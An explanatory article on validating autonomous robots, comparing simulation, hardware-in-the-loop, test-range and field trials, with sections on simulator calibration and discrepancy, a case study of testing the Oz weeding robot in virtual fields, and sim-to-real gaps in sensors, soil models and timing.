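# Simulation and physical field testing in the validation of autonomous robots

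## What is being tested, and the kinds of test

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but other robots survey the seabed, carry plates in restaurants or fly military missions. Before such a machine is put to work, someone has to judge how it will behave in places where it has never been tried. Engineers can run its software in a computer model of the world, thousands of times if necessary, or test the physical machine in the field. Simulated trials cost little, but it is uncertain how well their results apply to the real machine. Field trials give much more direct evidence, though only a limited number can be run.

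A hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle, about the size of a small car, serves as an example. It must cross 10 km of unmapped country in whatever weather it meets. It carries cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite navigation receiver. A crossing succeeds if the vehicle reaches the far side within two hours without getting stuck, rolling over, hitting anyone or needing help. All numbers given for the vehicle, here and later, are invented.

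The *agent* is the robot's decision-making software, its sensors and its body, in this case the driving software, cameras, motors and tyres. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects the outcome, including mud, rain, radio interference, cattle, people, other vehicles and, for a military machine, an enemy. The *operating conditions* are the range of places, weather, tasks and opponents for which the owners mean to use the robot. Because the body is part of the agent, the same software on softer tyres is a different agent, and test results from the original agent do not automatically carry over to the new one.

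### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that engineers built a system as specified, and validation means checking that the system does what its users need in real conditions. A robot can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if the specification requires a vehicle to stop for any obstacle taller than 30 cm, testers can verify the requirement by putting boxes in front of it and confirming that it stops every time. But the same vehicle would be unable to cross a meadow of knee-high grass, because it would stop for the grass too. In the United States Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), verification also concerns the specification, and validation concerns the operational need, "in the most realistic environment achievable".

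Both words also apply to simulations, with a slightly different meaning. Under *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole US Department of Defense, a model represents a system or process, and a simulation runs a model through time. Verifying a simulation means checking that it matches its developer's description and specifications, while validating it means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. A simulated hillside might be accurate enough to test route planning but far too inaccurate to predict wheel slip on wet clay, so "a validated simulation" means little unless the use is named. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that a simulation may serve a stated purpose.

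A claim that engineers "validated the robot in simulation" therefore depends on separately validating the simulation against the real world and the robot against its users' needs.

### Why the missing operator makes testing harder

Testers of an ordinary truck mostly measure how it brakes, what it can climb and how often it breaks down, because a driver supplies the judgement. An autonomous vehicle has no driver, so they must test its judgement too. The Department of Defense guidebook divides this judgement into a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. For the ground vehicle, observing means turning light and laser echoes into data. Orienting means working out what the data represent, for instance that a dark patch ahead is water about 3 m wide. Deciding means choosing a path, and acting means turning the wheels.

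Small faults can grow as they pass around this cycle, even if every component has passed its own tests. If a camera sits slightly crooked on its mount, the orienting step places the water half a metre too far to the left, and correctly working planning software picks a path straight into the water.

Before testing begins, engineers must specify what the robot should do without knowing all the situations it will meet. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", and a list of objects to avoid would omit any that appear unexpectedly. A human operator fills such gaps without noticing them. People also find new uses for old equipment. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, for example, was a weapon for static targets such as buildings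 until its users worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. When a machine has no operator, testers have to find out whether it can adapt in the same way.

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. For the ground vehicle, twelve factors (rain, light, slope, soil, vegetation and so on) with just six settings each produce 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations. Trying them all would take roughly six million years at one field crossing a day, or about 6,000 years at a thousand simulated crossings a day.

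Any test programme, simulated or physical, therefore covers only a sample of the possible cases. This is true of ordinary machines too, but engineers can often infer the untested cases from known physics. For example, if a truck stops in 20 m from one speed and 45 m from a higher one, its stopping distance from any speed in between will be between 20 m and 45 m. Engineers cannot safely make the same kind of inference about software that has learned from examples. In another of the guidebook's illustrations, a vision component might react to a certain shade of red whatever its shape, so it would pass every test that used only stop signs but would also stop the car for other things of that colour.

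### Chance and ignorance

Testers' uncertainty about a robot comes partly from chance variation and partly from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The Department of Defense's simulation instruction makes the same distinction.

Suppose the ground vehicle tries to climb a particular slope of wet clay, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. Even someone who knew *p* exactly could not predict the next attempt, because a stone may shift under a wheel. That is chance variation. Not knowing *p* is ignorance, and trials reduce it. After *n* independent attempts in the same conditions, the observed success rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

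√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If the vehicle's probability *p* of completing a climb is 0.9, estimating *p* from ten attempts gives a standard error of about 0.095, and a thousand attempts give about 0.0095. More testing makes the estimate more precise, but the vehicle still fails one climb in ten on average. To reduce failures, engineers must improve the vehicle or its users must keep it off wet clay.

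What counts as chance depends partly on what the testers measure. If they start measuring how wet the clay is, some of the variation that looked random becomes predictable. A thousand simulated climbs will give a precise estimate of the success rate on the simulated slope, but they won't show whether real clay behaves the same way.

### Replay and the closed loop

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into four parts: the state before the test, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. These parts apply to tests both in simulation and in the field. Tests differ in how much of the agent and the environment is physically present, and therefore in cost. The vehicle and the figures below are invented, and the figures exclude the cost of building the simulator or the test site.

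| Kind of test | Crossings per day | Cost per crossing | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | 2,000 | $1 | Nothing |
| Software in a simulated world | 1,000 | $5 | Nothing |
| Hardware in the loop | 10 | $200 | Bench equipment |
| Live vehicle, simulated participants | 3 | $6,000 | Vehicle and crew |
| Test range | 2 | $12,000 | Vehicle, crew and people playing bystanders |
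| Field trial | 1 | $30,000 | Vehicle, crew, public and livestock |

For a replay test, a person first drives the vehicle across country while it records all its sensor data. Engineers later run the software on this recording. Because both the software and the sensor data are real, engineers don't have to model anything, even the dirt on the lens. They can run each new version of the software on the same recording and count how many ditches it detects.

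The weakness of replay is that the software's decisions have no effect. If it commands a left turn where the human driver went right, the recording carries on to the right. In real operation, what the robot does now changes what it senses next. Write *s* for the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, *o* for what the sensors deliver and *a* for the action. At each moment *t*:

- the sensors produce *oₜ* from *sₜ*;
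- the software chooses *aₜ* from the observations so far;
- physics turns *sₜ*, *aₜ* and some chance disturbance, such as a gust of wind, into *sₜ₊₁*.

The robot's action helps determine the next state, which determines the next observation. A closed-loop test preserves this feedback loop. Replay is open-loop, because *oₜ₊₁* is read from a file regardless of *aₜ*. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026), a monograph on such machines, includes continuous feedback, which replay lacks, in its definition of the field.

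The omission can make software look better or worse than it is. If the software steers 1° off the correct heading, replay shows a tiny error repeated in every frame. In a closed loop, the same error, if nothing corrects it, puts the vehicle 1.75 m off its line after 100 m, where it sees ground that isn't in the recording and may have driven into a ditch. Conversely, software that wanders a little and steers back may match the human driver poorly frame by frame but still complete every crossing. Replay is therefore good for testing whether the robot would have seen a ditch, but rather poor for testing whether it would have got past it.

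### From a simulated world to open country

The cheapest way to test the software in a closed loop is to have it drive a simulated vehicle through simulated terrain. The software is real, and a computer calculates everything else, including the camera images, the grip of the tyres and the rain. The Department of Defense recommends using the exact software from the real system where practical, though it notes that a developer's intellectual property rights can make this difficult. A tester can run the same simulated thunderstorm a thousand times, moving one boulder by 10 cm between runs. Chur and colleagues list this repeatability among the main advantages of simulation, along with low cost and the absence of damage when something goes wrong. They also say that simulations differ from reality in friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise. These differences contribute to the *sim-to-real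 gap*, the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the matching physical situation.

Simulations can run faster than real time, which saves a lot of waiting. But some decision software works properly only at normal speed, and the Department of Defense warns that running it faster may make the test less realistic.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests deal with timing directly. Engineers put the vehicle's own computer on a bench, perhaps with a real camera or steering motor, and feed it simulated inputs. The components, their processing speed and their delays are real, while the terrain and the vehicle's movement remain calculated. As Chur and colleagues explain, a robot's software typically consists of many separate programs that run at the same time and exchange messages at different rates. On a fast office computer a warning about an obstacle may arrive promptly.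 If it arrives 200 milliseconds late on the vehicle's own computer, a vehicle moving at 3 m/s has travelled another 60 cm. Finding such faults takes patience, because a two-hour crossing on the bench lasts two hours. (The abbreviation HITL can cause confusion here. In the Department of Defense guidebook it stands for *human* in the loop, a test in which a person works with the robot's software in a virtual world.)

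The next step tests the real vehicle on real ground, in real weather, and simulates some of the vehicles and people around it. Defence testers distinguish live, virtual and constructive testing. Live testing uses real equipment, virtual testing has real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive testing has simulated people operating simulated equipment. The ground vehicle might drive across an actual field while a computer inserts thirty trucks, or a pedestrian who steps out from behind a hedge, into its sensor data. The simulation covers both these participants and their appearance to the sensors. A collision with the simulated pedestrian injures nobody, but the vehicle can still roll over. Combining real and simulated elements takes specialist work, since a simulated truck that lags behind its proper position gives the robot a problem that no real truck would. The Department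 of Defense advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive elements and add live ones as the system matures.

Defence documents often use "simulation" to include such mixtures. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for the tests that come before a system enters service. It covers hardware-in-the-loop set-ups and live, virtual and constructive environments whenever their results replace live data that the evaluation requires. It allows this where scale, safety or the limits of testing rule out a live event, or where testers cannot obtain the enemy equipment the system is meant to face.

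On a test range, the other participants are physical as well. Testers dig the ditch, wet the clay, drive the other vehicles and hire people to walk about at a safe distance. They can stop the robot by remote control and set up nearly the same situation again the next morning. The robot interacts with the world without a computer model in between, but the range still stands in for open country. It could therefore count as a model under the Department of Defense definition, which includes physical objects. The robot's body can be a stand-in too. For aircraft, the Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics to small unmanned aircraft, then to the X-62A VISTA, a fighter that imitates other aircraft, and finally to the aircraft that will carry the software in service. If engineers adjust the software on the same five ditches for months, the vehicle may learn to handle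 those ditches well without handling others as well.

A field trial tests the complete robot in conditions like those of its intended use, with unprepared ground and uncontrolled weather. The main reason to run one is that it includes factors the designers never thought to model. Field trials cost money, put passers-by at risk and give testers less control over conditions. Testers may wait three weeks for fog, and they cannot repeat a crossing exactly because the first one leaves ruts that alter the second. A field trial also differs from ordinary use in some respects, since a crew usually follows the vehicle with a stop button and the trial happens in one region during one season. Ten crossings of a valley in October are direct evidence about that valley in that month. Their relevance to another valley in March depends on how similar the two are and on whether anyone can predict how the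 robot will respond to the differences.

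## When a simulation result counts as evidence about the real robot

Suppose the ground vehicle's software completes 950 of 1,000 simulated climbs up a slope of wet clay. The result is evidence about real clay only if a simulated pass is more likely for a vehicle that would climb the real slope than for one that would slide back down it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(simulated pass | the real vehicle would succeed) / P(simulated pass | the real vehicle would fail).

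A simulator that leaves out wheel slip might pass 95% of the vehicles that would succeed on the real slope and also 95% of those that would fail, because the real failures all come from slipping. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1, so a pass gives no information about the real slope. If engineers add realistic slip and only 19% of the vehicles that would fail still pass, the ratio rises to 5. Someone who had thought success and failure equally likely should then put the odds of success at five to one after a pass.

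Engineers can rarely measure this ratio, because they don't have a fleet of good and bad vehicles to try on both kinds of slope. They have to argue for it indirectly by stating the claim, modelling the factors that decide the outcome, comparing the model with physical data, and showing that the claim lies within the range of conditions the comparison covered.

A simulation result can only support a specific claim, such as that a vehicle with its current software and tyres climbs slopes of up to 15° on clay with up to 25% water, without help, at least nine times in ten. "The vehicle can handle clay" is too vague. Engineers can use the specific claim to work out what the simulator must get right. For a fixed route, the simulator must get grip and motor power right, but the colour of the mud doesn't matter. The colour may matter a great deal if the vehicle uses a camera to choose its route.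 Engineers can check whether a factor affects the result by varying it in the simulator, but only if they have thought to include it.

The comparison with physical data also has to include tests that an inaccurate simulator could fail. If the vehicle climbs only gentle slopes, it will succeed every time both in the field and in simulation, and that agreement will be little evidence that the simulator is accurate on steep ones. Engineers should also set aside some physical climbs for the comparison and tune the simulator on the rest, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match the data used to tune it and still be wrong about other climbs.

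### From tested soils to untested ones

Suppose the engineers drive the vehicle up forty sandy slopes, with 5% to 20% water in the sand and gradients of up to 15°, and repeat each climb in simulation. Simulated wheel slip, the share of the wheels' turning that doesn't carry the vehicle forward, is always within 3 percentage points of the measured value. The *validation domain* is the range of conditions in which someone has made such comparisons. Relying on a simulated climb at 10° on sand with 12% water is interpolation, because those conditions lie inside the domain, while relying on a simulated climb on wet clay, which lies outside it, is extrapolation. Sand provides grip mainly through friction between its grains, and wet clay largely because its particles stick together, so a simulation that agrees well with tests on sand could be inaccurate on clay.

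Interpolation depends on the simulator's error changing gradually between the tested points. That is often a reasonable assumption, but a clay that is firm at 15% water and greasy at 25% may change abruptly in between, and comparisons at only those two water contents would miss the change.

It is hard to predict how learned software will respond to inputs between those already tested. Simulation can run the actual software under the untested conditions, so engineers only have to assume that the simulator's error there is similar to its error under nearby conditions. This assumption is safer for wheel slip than for camera images, where a small error in the image can change what the software recognises.

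A list of tested ranges can also make the validation domain look larger than it is. If the engineers tested dry sand up to 15° but wet sand only up to 5°, a wet slope of 15° is within the tested ranges of both moisture and gradient, even though nobody has compared the simulation with the robot in similar conditions. With twelve factors instead of two, forty climbs will miss nearly all such combinations.

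### The discrepancy between simulator and reality

The standard mathematical treatment of simulator error comes from two statisticians. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to calibrate a simulator, that is, to set its unknown parameters from physical observations, while allowing for the simulator being wrong. In the notation of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, their model is

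zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

For the ground vehicle, the terms could be:

- zᵢ is the wheel slip that testers measure on the *i*-th physical climb.
- xᵢ stands for the known conditions of that climb, such as gradient and water content.
- θ stands for parameters of the simulator whose values nobody knows exactly, such as a grip coefficient.
- η(xᵢ, θ) is the slip that the simulator calculates for those conditions and that grip.
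- δ(xᵢ) is the *discrepancy*, the difference between real slip and simulated slip that remains even with the best value of θ. It can vary with the conditions.
- εᵢ is measurement noise.

(The 2001 version also multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown constant, as *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) sets out.)

Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate θ and δ together. Since the discrepancy δ is an unknown function, they describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, which lets the analyst specify how smooth δ is likely to be. For example, if the simulator underestimates slip by 4 points at 10°, it probably underestimates it by a similar amount at 11°.

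Many calibrations leave out δ, which amounts to assuming that the simulator would be perfect with the right parameters. The review *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) accepts this where there is strong evidence that the simulator is accurate, but says such evidence is rare.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed what can go wrong, using an example simple enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort *x* into work *y*. The simulator is *y* = β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). O'Hagan gives these estimates of β when the analyst ignores the discrepancy, with standard deviations in brackets:

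| Number of measurements | Effort between 0.1 and 4 | Effort between 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 11 measurements at low effort, the estimate is about three standard deviations below the true value, and with 91 it is more than six below. The calibration has lowered β to make up for the missing friction, so extra data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The estimates in the two columns also converge on different values, which would be a useful warning in practice, because a simulator that needs one grip coefficient to match gentle slopes and another to match steep ones is probably missing something.

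The wrong efficiency value predicts reasonably well near the calibration data and less well further away. At an effort of 6, a simulator calibrated on the lower range predicts 3.39 units of work, while the real machine delivers 3.00. Using the true efficiency of 0.65 would make this prediction worse, at 3.90, because the simulator would still lack friction.

In a second example from O'Hagan, an object heats up and then cools, and its temperature peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy and calibrates on 91 measurements between times 0.1 and 1, while the object is still warming, predicts a peak of 19.42 at time 5.00. With measurements up to time 4, well past the peak, the analyst predicts 11.85. This is much closer, but the stated standard deviation is only 0.08, so the true value is four standard deviations away.

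Adding the discrepancy term solves only part of the problem. In the machine example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that it corrected predictions within the range of the data. The estimate of β became much less certain, which was more realistic, but it still missed the true value because, for any θ, some δ makes the model fit reality perfectly. Suppose the vehicle's wheels slip 20% on a certain slope. A simulator with a grip of 0.40 might calculate 15%, leaving a discrepancy of 5 percentage points, while a grip of 0.35 might give 20% and no discrepancy. The engineers cannot find out which explanation is right by repeating the climb.

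The data alone cannot separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, and Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they made realistic prior assumptions about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's account, the analyst specified that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and then becomes increasingly negative, as anyone who knew about friction would expect. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that all calibration methods require assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the parameters correctly.

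This matters less for prediction inside the validation domain. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that, in the setting they studied, the method's predictions converge on the true physical response, even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable. This doesn't extend to extrapolation, because nothing is known about δ far from the data and the prediction there depends on the calibrated simulator alone. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which proposes a rival method, likewise reports that the popular methods work well for interpolation but not for extrapolation.

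A ground vehicle simulator that matches forty climbs on sand may use a grip coefficient that also reflects tyre stiffness and whatever the modellers left out. That coefficient can still work well on sand, but engineers have no reason to expect it to work on clay or with softer tyres.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of open country

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz objected more generally in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They use "verify" to mean establish truth, a stronger sense than the engineering one. Proof is possible in a closed system such as formal logic, where people define all the parts. In an open system such as a hillside, water enters from outside and the soil varies from one metre to the next, so the modeller must fill the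 gaps with assumptions.

Their argument rests partly on logic. A model and its assumptions together imply a certain observation. If the observation turns out otherwise, the model or an assumption is wrong, though it may be unclear which. If the observation matches the prediction, the model may still be false, because a different model could imply the same thing or two errors could have cancelled out. For example, a simulator with too much grip and too little motor power may predict the right climbing speed on every slope the engineers try. Oreskes and colleagues said that agreement with observation can confirm a model to a degree, but never completely.

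The usual reply is that engineers don't need a true model, because validation concerns only a stated use. A town map that treats the Earth as flat is false, but it still works for finding the post office. The discrepancy term doesn't need to be true either. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for this kind of analysis, explains that the discrepancy has no "true" value and is a manageable way to represent an extremely complex difference between the model and reality.

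This reply works only to the extent that the use really is limited. If the vehicle will only ever climb sandy slopes like the forty its engineers tested, the simulator's agreement with those tests is a good reason to trust it. A vehicle for unmapped country will eventually leave the tested conditions, probably without anyone noticing, and the objection of Oreskes and colleagues then applies in full.

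### Why simulation is better at finding faults

A simulated failure is useful even when the simulator is poor, because one confirmed example is enough to show that a fault exists. If the simulated vehicle drives into a ditch, engineers can check the failure by reading the logs, finding the line of code responsible, or testing the real vehicle at a ditch. They can then fix the fault if it is real, and a false alarm wastes only a few hours.

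Showing that there are no faults is much harder, because the claim covers every situation in the operating conditions. A thousand simulated passes provide some evidence about situations like those simulated, but none about a fault that appears only when mud covers the laser scanner if the simulator did not include mud.

Engineers can also use guided searches to find faults. A pilot study described in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025) used a search program to arrange obstacles for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and uncovered failures that manual testing often misses. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to guide the search. One model writes a scenario, another criticises it, and a simulator runs it. The scores then guide the next attempt.

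Hodge and colleagues relate such searches to ISO 21448, a safety standard that sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. A search moves unsafe scenarios from the unknown group to the known one, where engineers can deal with them. It can't show that no unsafe scenarios remain unknown, and Hodge and colleagues note that a written description of the operating conditions may not capture every possible scenario. Because the search deliberately picks hard cases, it also gives no estimate of how often the robot will fail in ordinary use.

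### The weeding robot in virtual fields

Oz, a robot made by the French company Naïo Technologies, weeds vegetable fields. It weighs 120 kg with its tools and drives between the rows at 0.4 m/s, following the plants with a laser scanner. At the end of a row, it uses its cameras to find the red stakes that mark the row's limits, then makes a U-turn into the next row. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, tested Oz's navigation software in simulation while Naïo tested the robot outdoors. The LAAS researchers did not learn the field results until they had analysed their own.

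Until then, Naïo's engineers had usually run a single simulated mission before taking new software into a field. According to *The virtual lands of Oz*, the full account of the study, they considered the simulation too unrealistic to justify more. They had built a detailed model of wheels on soil, but it needed more computing power than they had, so they replaced the wheels with plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground.

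LAAS used the same crude simulator and ran far more tests. A program generated 80 random fields of cabbages or leeks, with one to three rows, uneven ground, weeds and some missing plants. LAAS ran each field five times because the software did not always behave the same way. The 400 runs took about a day. Another program checked each run for faults such as collisions, leaving the field, weeding the rows in the wrong order, and stopping too late after an error. Naïo held five half-day field sessions, each with an hour or two of actual testing, and recorded 23 navigation failures.

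Of the simulated runs, 192 (48%) failed. In 23 of the 80 fields, some runs passed and others failed, so a single pass in one of those fields would have been misleading even about how the robot performs in simulation. LAAS and Naïo then traced the causes of the failures.

| Fault in the real robot | Field trials | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns that leave the robot badly placed | Found (15 failures) | Found |
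| Steering wrongly after losing sight of the row | Found (4 failures) | Found |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | Found (1 failure) | Found after a change to the checks |
| Seeing one red stake as two | Found (2 failures) | Missed |
| Skidding and misjudging distance travelled | Found (1 failure) | Missed |
| U-turns that take more space than allowed | Not noticed | Found |

The field trials had revealed five faults, and simulation reproduced three of them. Those three caused 20 of the 23 field failures, or 87%, the figure Waeselynck and colleagues report. That figure is a little generous, because the researchers detected the slow alignment in simulation only after learning about it from the field results and rewriting a check they had switched off. Without the slow alignment, the share is 19 of 23, or 83%. Simulation also did not reproduce every failure as it happened outdoors. Two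 of the steering failures happened where many neighbouring plants had not grown, and the virtual rows never had gaps that long. The simulated robot instead lost sight of the plants on bumpy ground and then made the same kind of mistake.

The two missed faults depended on conditions that the simulator lacked. The simulated stakes stood out sharply against a plain background, so the cameras never saw double. Skidding was unlikely to show up because the simulated wheels had no friction with the ground. If Oz had passed all 400 runs, the result would have been no evidence that it didn't skid.

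The crude physics was good enough to reproduce the U-turn fault, which caused most of the failures both in simulation and in the field. Naïo eventually rewrote the whole function. Simulation also showed that U-turns could exceed the permitted space, which the field tests had missed, perhaps because the operators had not measured the turns. Naïo changed its instructions to leave the robot more room.

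The simulation also produced false alarms. The robot seemed to stop late after errors because of a bug in the simulator, and it went too fast downhill because the simulator ignored engine braking. The virtual ground was rougher than real fields, so the 48% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often Oz would fail on a farm.

One robot and five short field sessions are too few to establish a general rate. The finding does agree with earlier work, described in *The virtual lands of Oz*, on an experimental rough-terrain robot called Mana. Only one of 33 faults in Mana's navigation software needed a highly realistic simulation to reproduce it. But both studies count only faults that people eventually discovered, so the number that remained is unknown. Naïo acted on the finding by moving to a simpler simulator that was easier to maintain and running a more varied set of tests on it.

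### Where simulation may be enough

For some claims, engineers can reasonably do without new field trials. One example involves a robot that carries boxes around a closed warehouse. The floor is flat, the lights are always on, and the owner has measured the shelves, the grip of the floor and the robot's stopping distance at every permitted load. If the simulator agrees with those measurements, it is probably good enough to predict whether a new arrangement of shelves will cause traffic jams. The owner controls the environment and can keep it inside the validation domain, which nobody can do with open country. An error would also do little harm, since the robots would queue until someone moved a shelf. The same simulator would be weaker evidence that the robot never hits a person, because people move unpredictably and a mistake would do much more harm.

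In the experiment behind *Development and verification of a simulation for leveraging results* (2019), participants programmed a mobile robot to find and move objects as fast as possible from any starting point in a set area. The simulation's developers checked that it reproduced the physical robot's results. The area was bounded, the task was fixed and the outcome was a single number, the completion time, so the simulation had relatively few ways to be wrong.

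Simulation can also suffice for a regression test, which checks whether a change to the software has broken something that used to work. Here engineers compare two versions in the same simulator, and some of the simulator's errors cancel. Write *r* for a version's real success rate, *s* for its simulated one and *b* for the difference *s* − *r*. Then

s₂ − s₁ = (r₂ − r₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

If the simulator overestimates both versions' success rates by the same amount, the last bracket is zero and the simulated change equals the real one. Suppose the ground vehicle's old software succeeds in 88% of crossings in the field and 94% in simulation, and a new version succeeds in 91% in simulation. The simulator overestimates the old version's success rate by 6 points, but the 3-point drop between versions is still a good reason to hold the new one back.

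The cancellation depends on the change leaving *b* about the same. A correction to how the software stores its maps probably does. But a new version that takes wet slopes at twice the speed relies much more heavily on simulated grip, even if the programmer changed only one number, so the engineers would need to test it again on real clay.

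## Where simulated and real behaviour differ, and how the difference is measured

The bias *b* in a simulated success rate comes from particular errors in the simulated world, such as too much grip or a camera lens that never gets dirty. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the subject, separate the difference between the simulated and real environments from the *performance gap*, the difference in results:

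performance gap = | *J*(simulation) − *J*(reality) |

Here *J* is the robot's average score. A simulator with large errors can still have a small performance gap, for example on gentle slopes that the vehicle climbs every time. On a slope near the vehicle's limit, simulated clay that is 10% too slippery could make the simulated vehicle fail most of the climbs that the real one completes. *Physical AI* points out that errors also tend to grow in a closed loop.

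### Laser scanners and cameras in bad weather

A laser scanner sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. Fog droplets scatter some of the light on the way out and more on the way back. The echo from an object at distance *R* is therefore multiplied by e^(−2α*R*), where the extinction coefficient α measures how quickly the fog dims light. With α at 0.03 per metre, a tree 50 m away returns about 5% of the light it would return in clear air. Droplets close to the scanner also produce echoes.

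Physics-based simulators calculate these effects from a few numbers, such as α or the rain rate. They often oversimplify, according to *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), because real weather varies widely and interacts with the scanner in complex ways. The scanner's own processing also affects which objects it detects. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a collection of 7,527 real and 12,000 simulated scans in fog, contains the full returning light signal. Its analysis found that the conventional method of picking out peaks in that signal discards most of the echoes from objects in dense fog. A simulator that leaves out this step would include trees that the real scanner misses in the data it gives the software. The real scans were made in artificial fog, so they only approximate natural weather.

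*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) examined two sets of real winter driving data and found that, contrary to what engineers expect, software detected objects in laser scans more accurately as snowfall increased. Falling snow added noise, but the objects also returned many more laser points, which outweighed it. Yang and Bos suspect that snow settling on vehicles enlarges them and makes their shiny surfaces scatter light in all directions, but they have not yet confirmed this. A simulator that only adds snowflakes to the air would predict worse detection.

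Aljalbout and colleagues note that many fast simulators assume an ideal pinhole camera and omit lens flare, so a vehicle driving into a low sun would get a much clearer picture in simulation than outdoors.

Song, Gates and Fairley (2025), in *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC*, describe how a US Army research centre validates its vehicle simulation one component at a time and then as a whole system. They say that a model validated in normal conditions can be extended to rain, fog and dust. This is extrapolation unless the model is also compared with real behaviour in those conditions, and the snow data show that a plausible model can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

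### Wheels on soft ground

Some of the clearest measurements of soil-model error come from research on planetary rovers. *RoverDevKit* (2026) compares a model of a wheel on soil, part of a design toolkit for small lunar rovers, with measurements from three single-wheel test rigs. On the soils and wheels that suited the model, its median error was 24–27% for drawbar pull, the pulling force left after the wheel has overcome its own resistance. The model also underestimated how far a slipping wheel digs itself in, by a median of 52% on one set of measurements.

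On a rig with a small, lightly loaded wheel and dense soil, the real wheel sank only 1–14 mm, but the model calculated about 24 mm. Its median errors on this rig were 135% for pull and 385% for sinkage. The model treats the wheel as rigid and calculates how deep it must sink before the soil can carry its weight. For this rig, the calculated sinkage stayed near 24 mm almost regardless of the soil stiffness entered, so engineers could not have corrected the error by adjusting the stiffness.

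More detailed models calculate how the soil itself moves, but they need a lot of computing power. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025) compares simulated wheel slip on slopes with NASA laboratory results for a small test rover. The simulated soil bin was only 5 m long, 1/2,000 of the length of a 10 km crossing, yet the modellers still used coarser soil particles in it than in their smaller tests.

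A crude soil model can be good enough to train a robot. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026) trained driving software on a deliberately simple one, and the software also worked on real loose sand. The soil parameters had been adjusted by hand. Raising the sinkage exponent, which sets how steeply the soil's resistance increases with depth, from 1.1 to 1.9 gave a much closer match to measured pull. The new value may partly make up for something the model lacks, as the efficiency value did in O'Hagan's machine example.

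### Delays, worn parts and other people

In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded force instantly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real motors lag, gears have play, and the power electronics add hundreds of microseconds of delay. Messages between components can also get lost, and many robots respond by slowing to a safe stop. Simulations almost never include this response.

Computing load can cause much longer delays. Suppose the ground vehicle's planning software needs 80 milliseconds in open grass and 400 in a thicket, where it has more obstacles to process. At 3 m/s, the vehicle travels almost a metre further in the thicket before it reacts. A simulator that pauses the simulated world while the software calculates hides this delay. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, with a setting that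 keeps the simulated world moving while the software calculates.

Simulated robots are usually identical and never age, whereas real ones leave the factory slightly different from one another and their joints loosen with use. As a battery ages or cools, its voltage drops further under load, so the motors have less force for a steep climb. Li and colleagues report how such changes affected robot control programs on a benchmark called SEAR. The programs' success rate fell from 94.4% to 66.0% when the experimenters introduced hidden hardware faults, and to 9% when they moved the camera. All the trials were simulated, so they measure the programs' sensitivity to a changed body, not the gap between a simulated robot and a worn real one.

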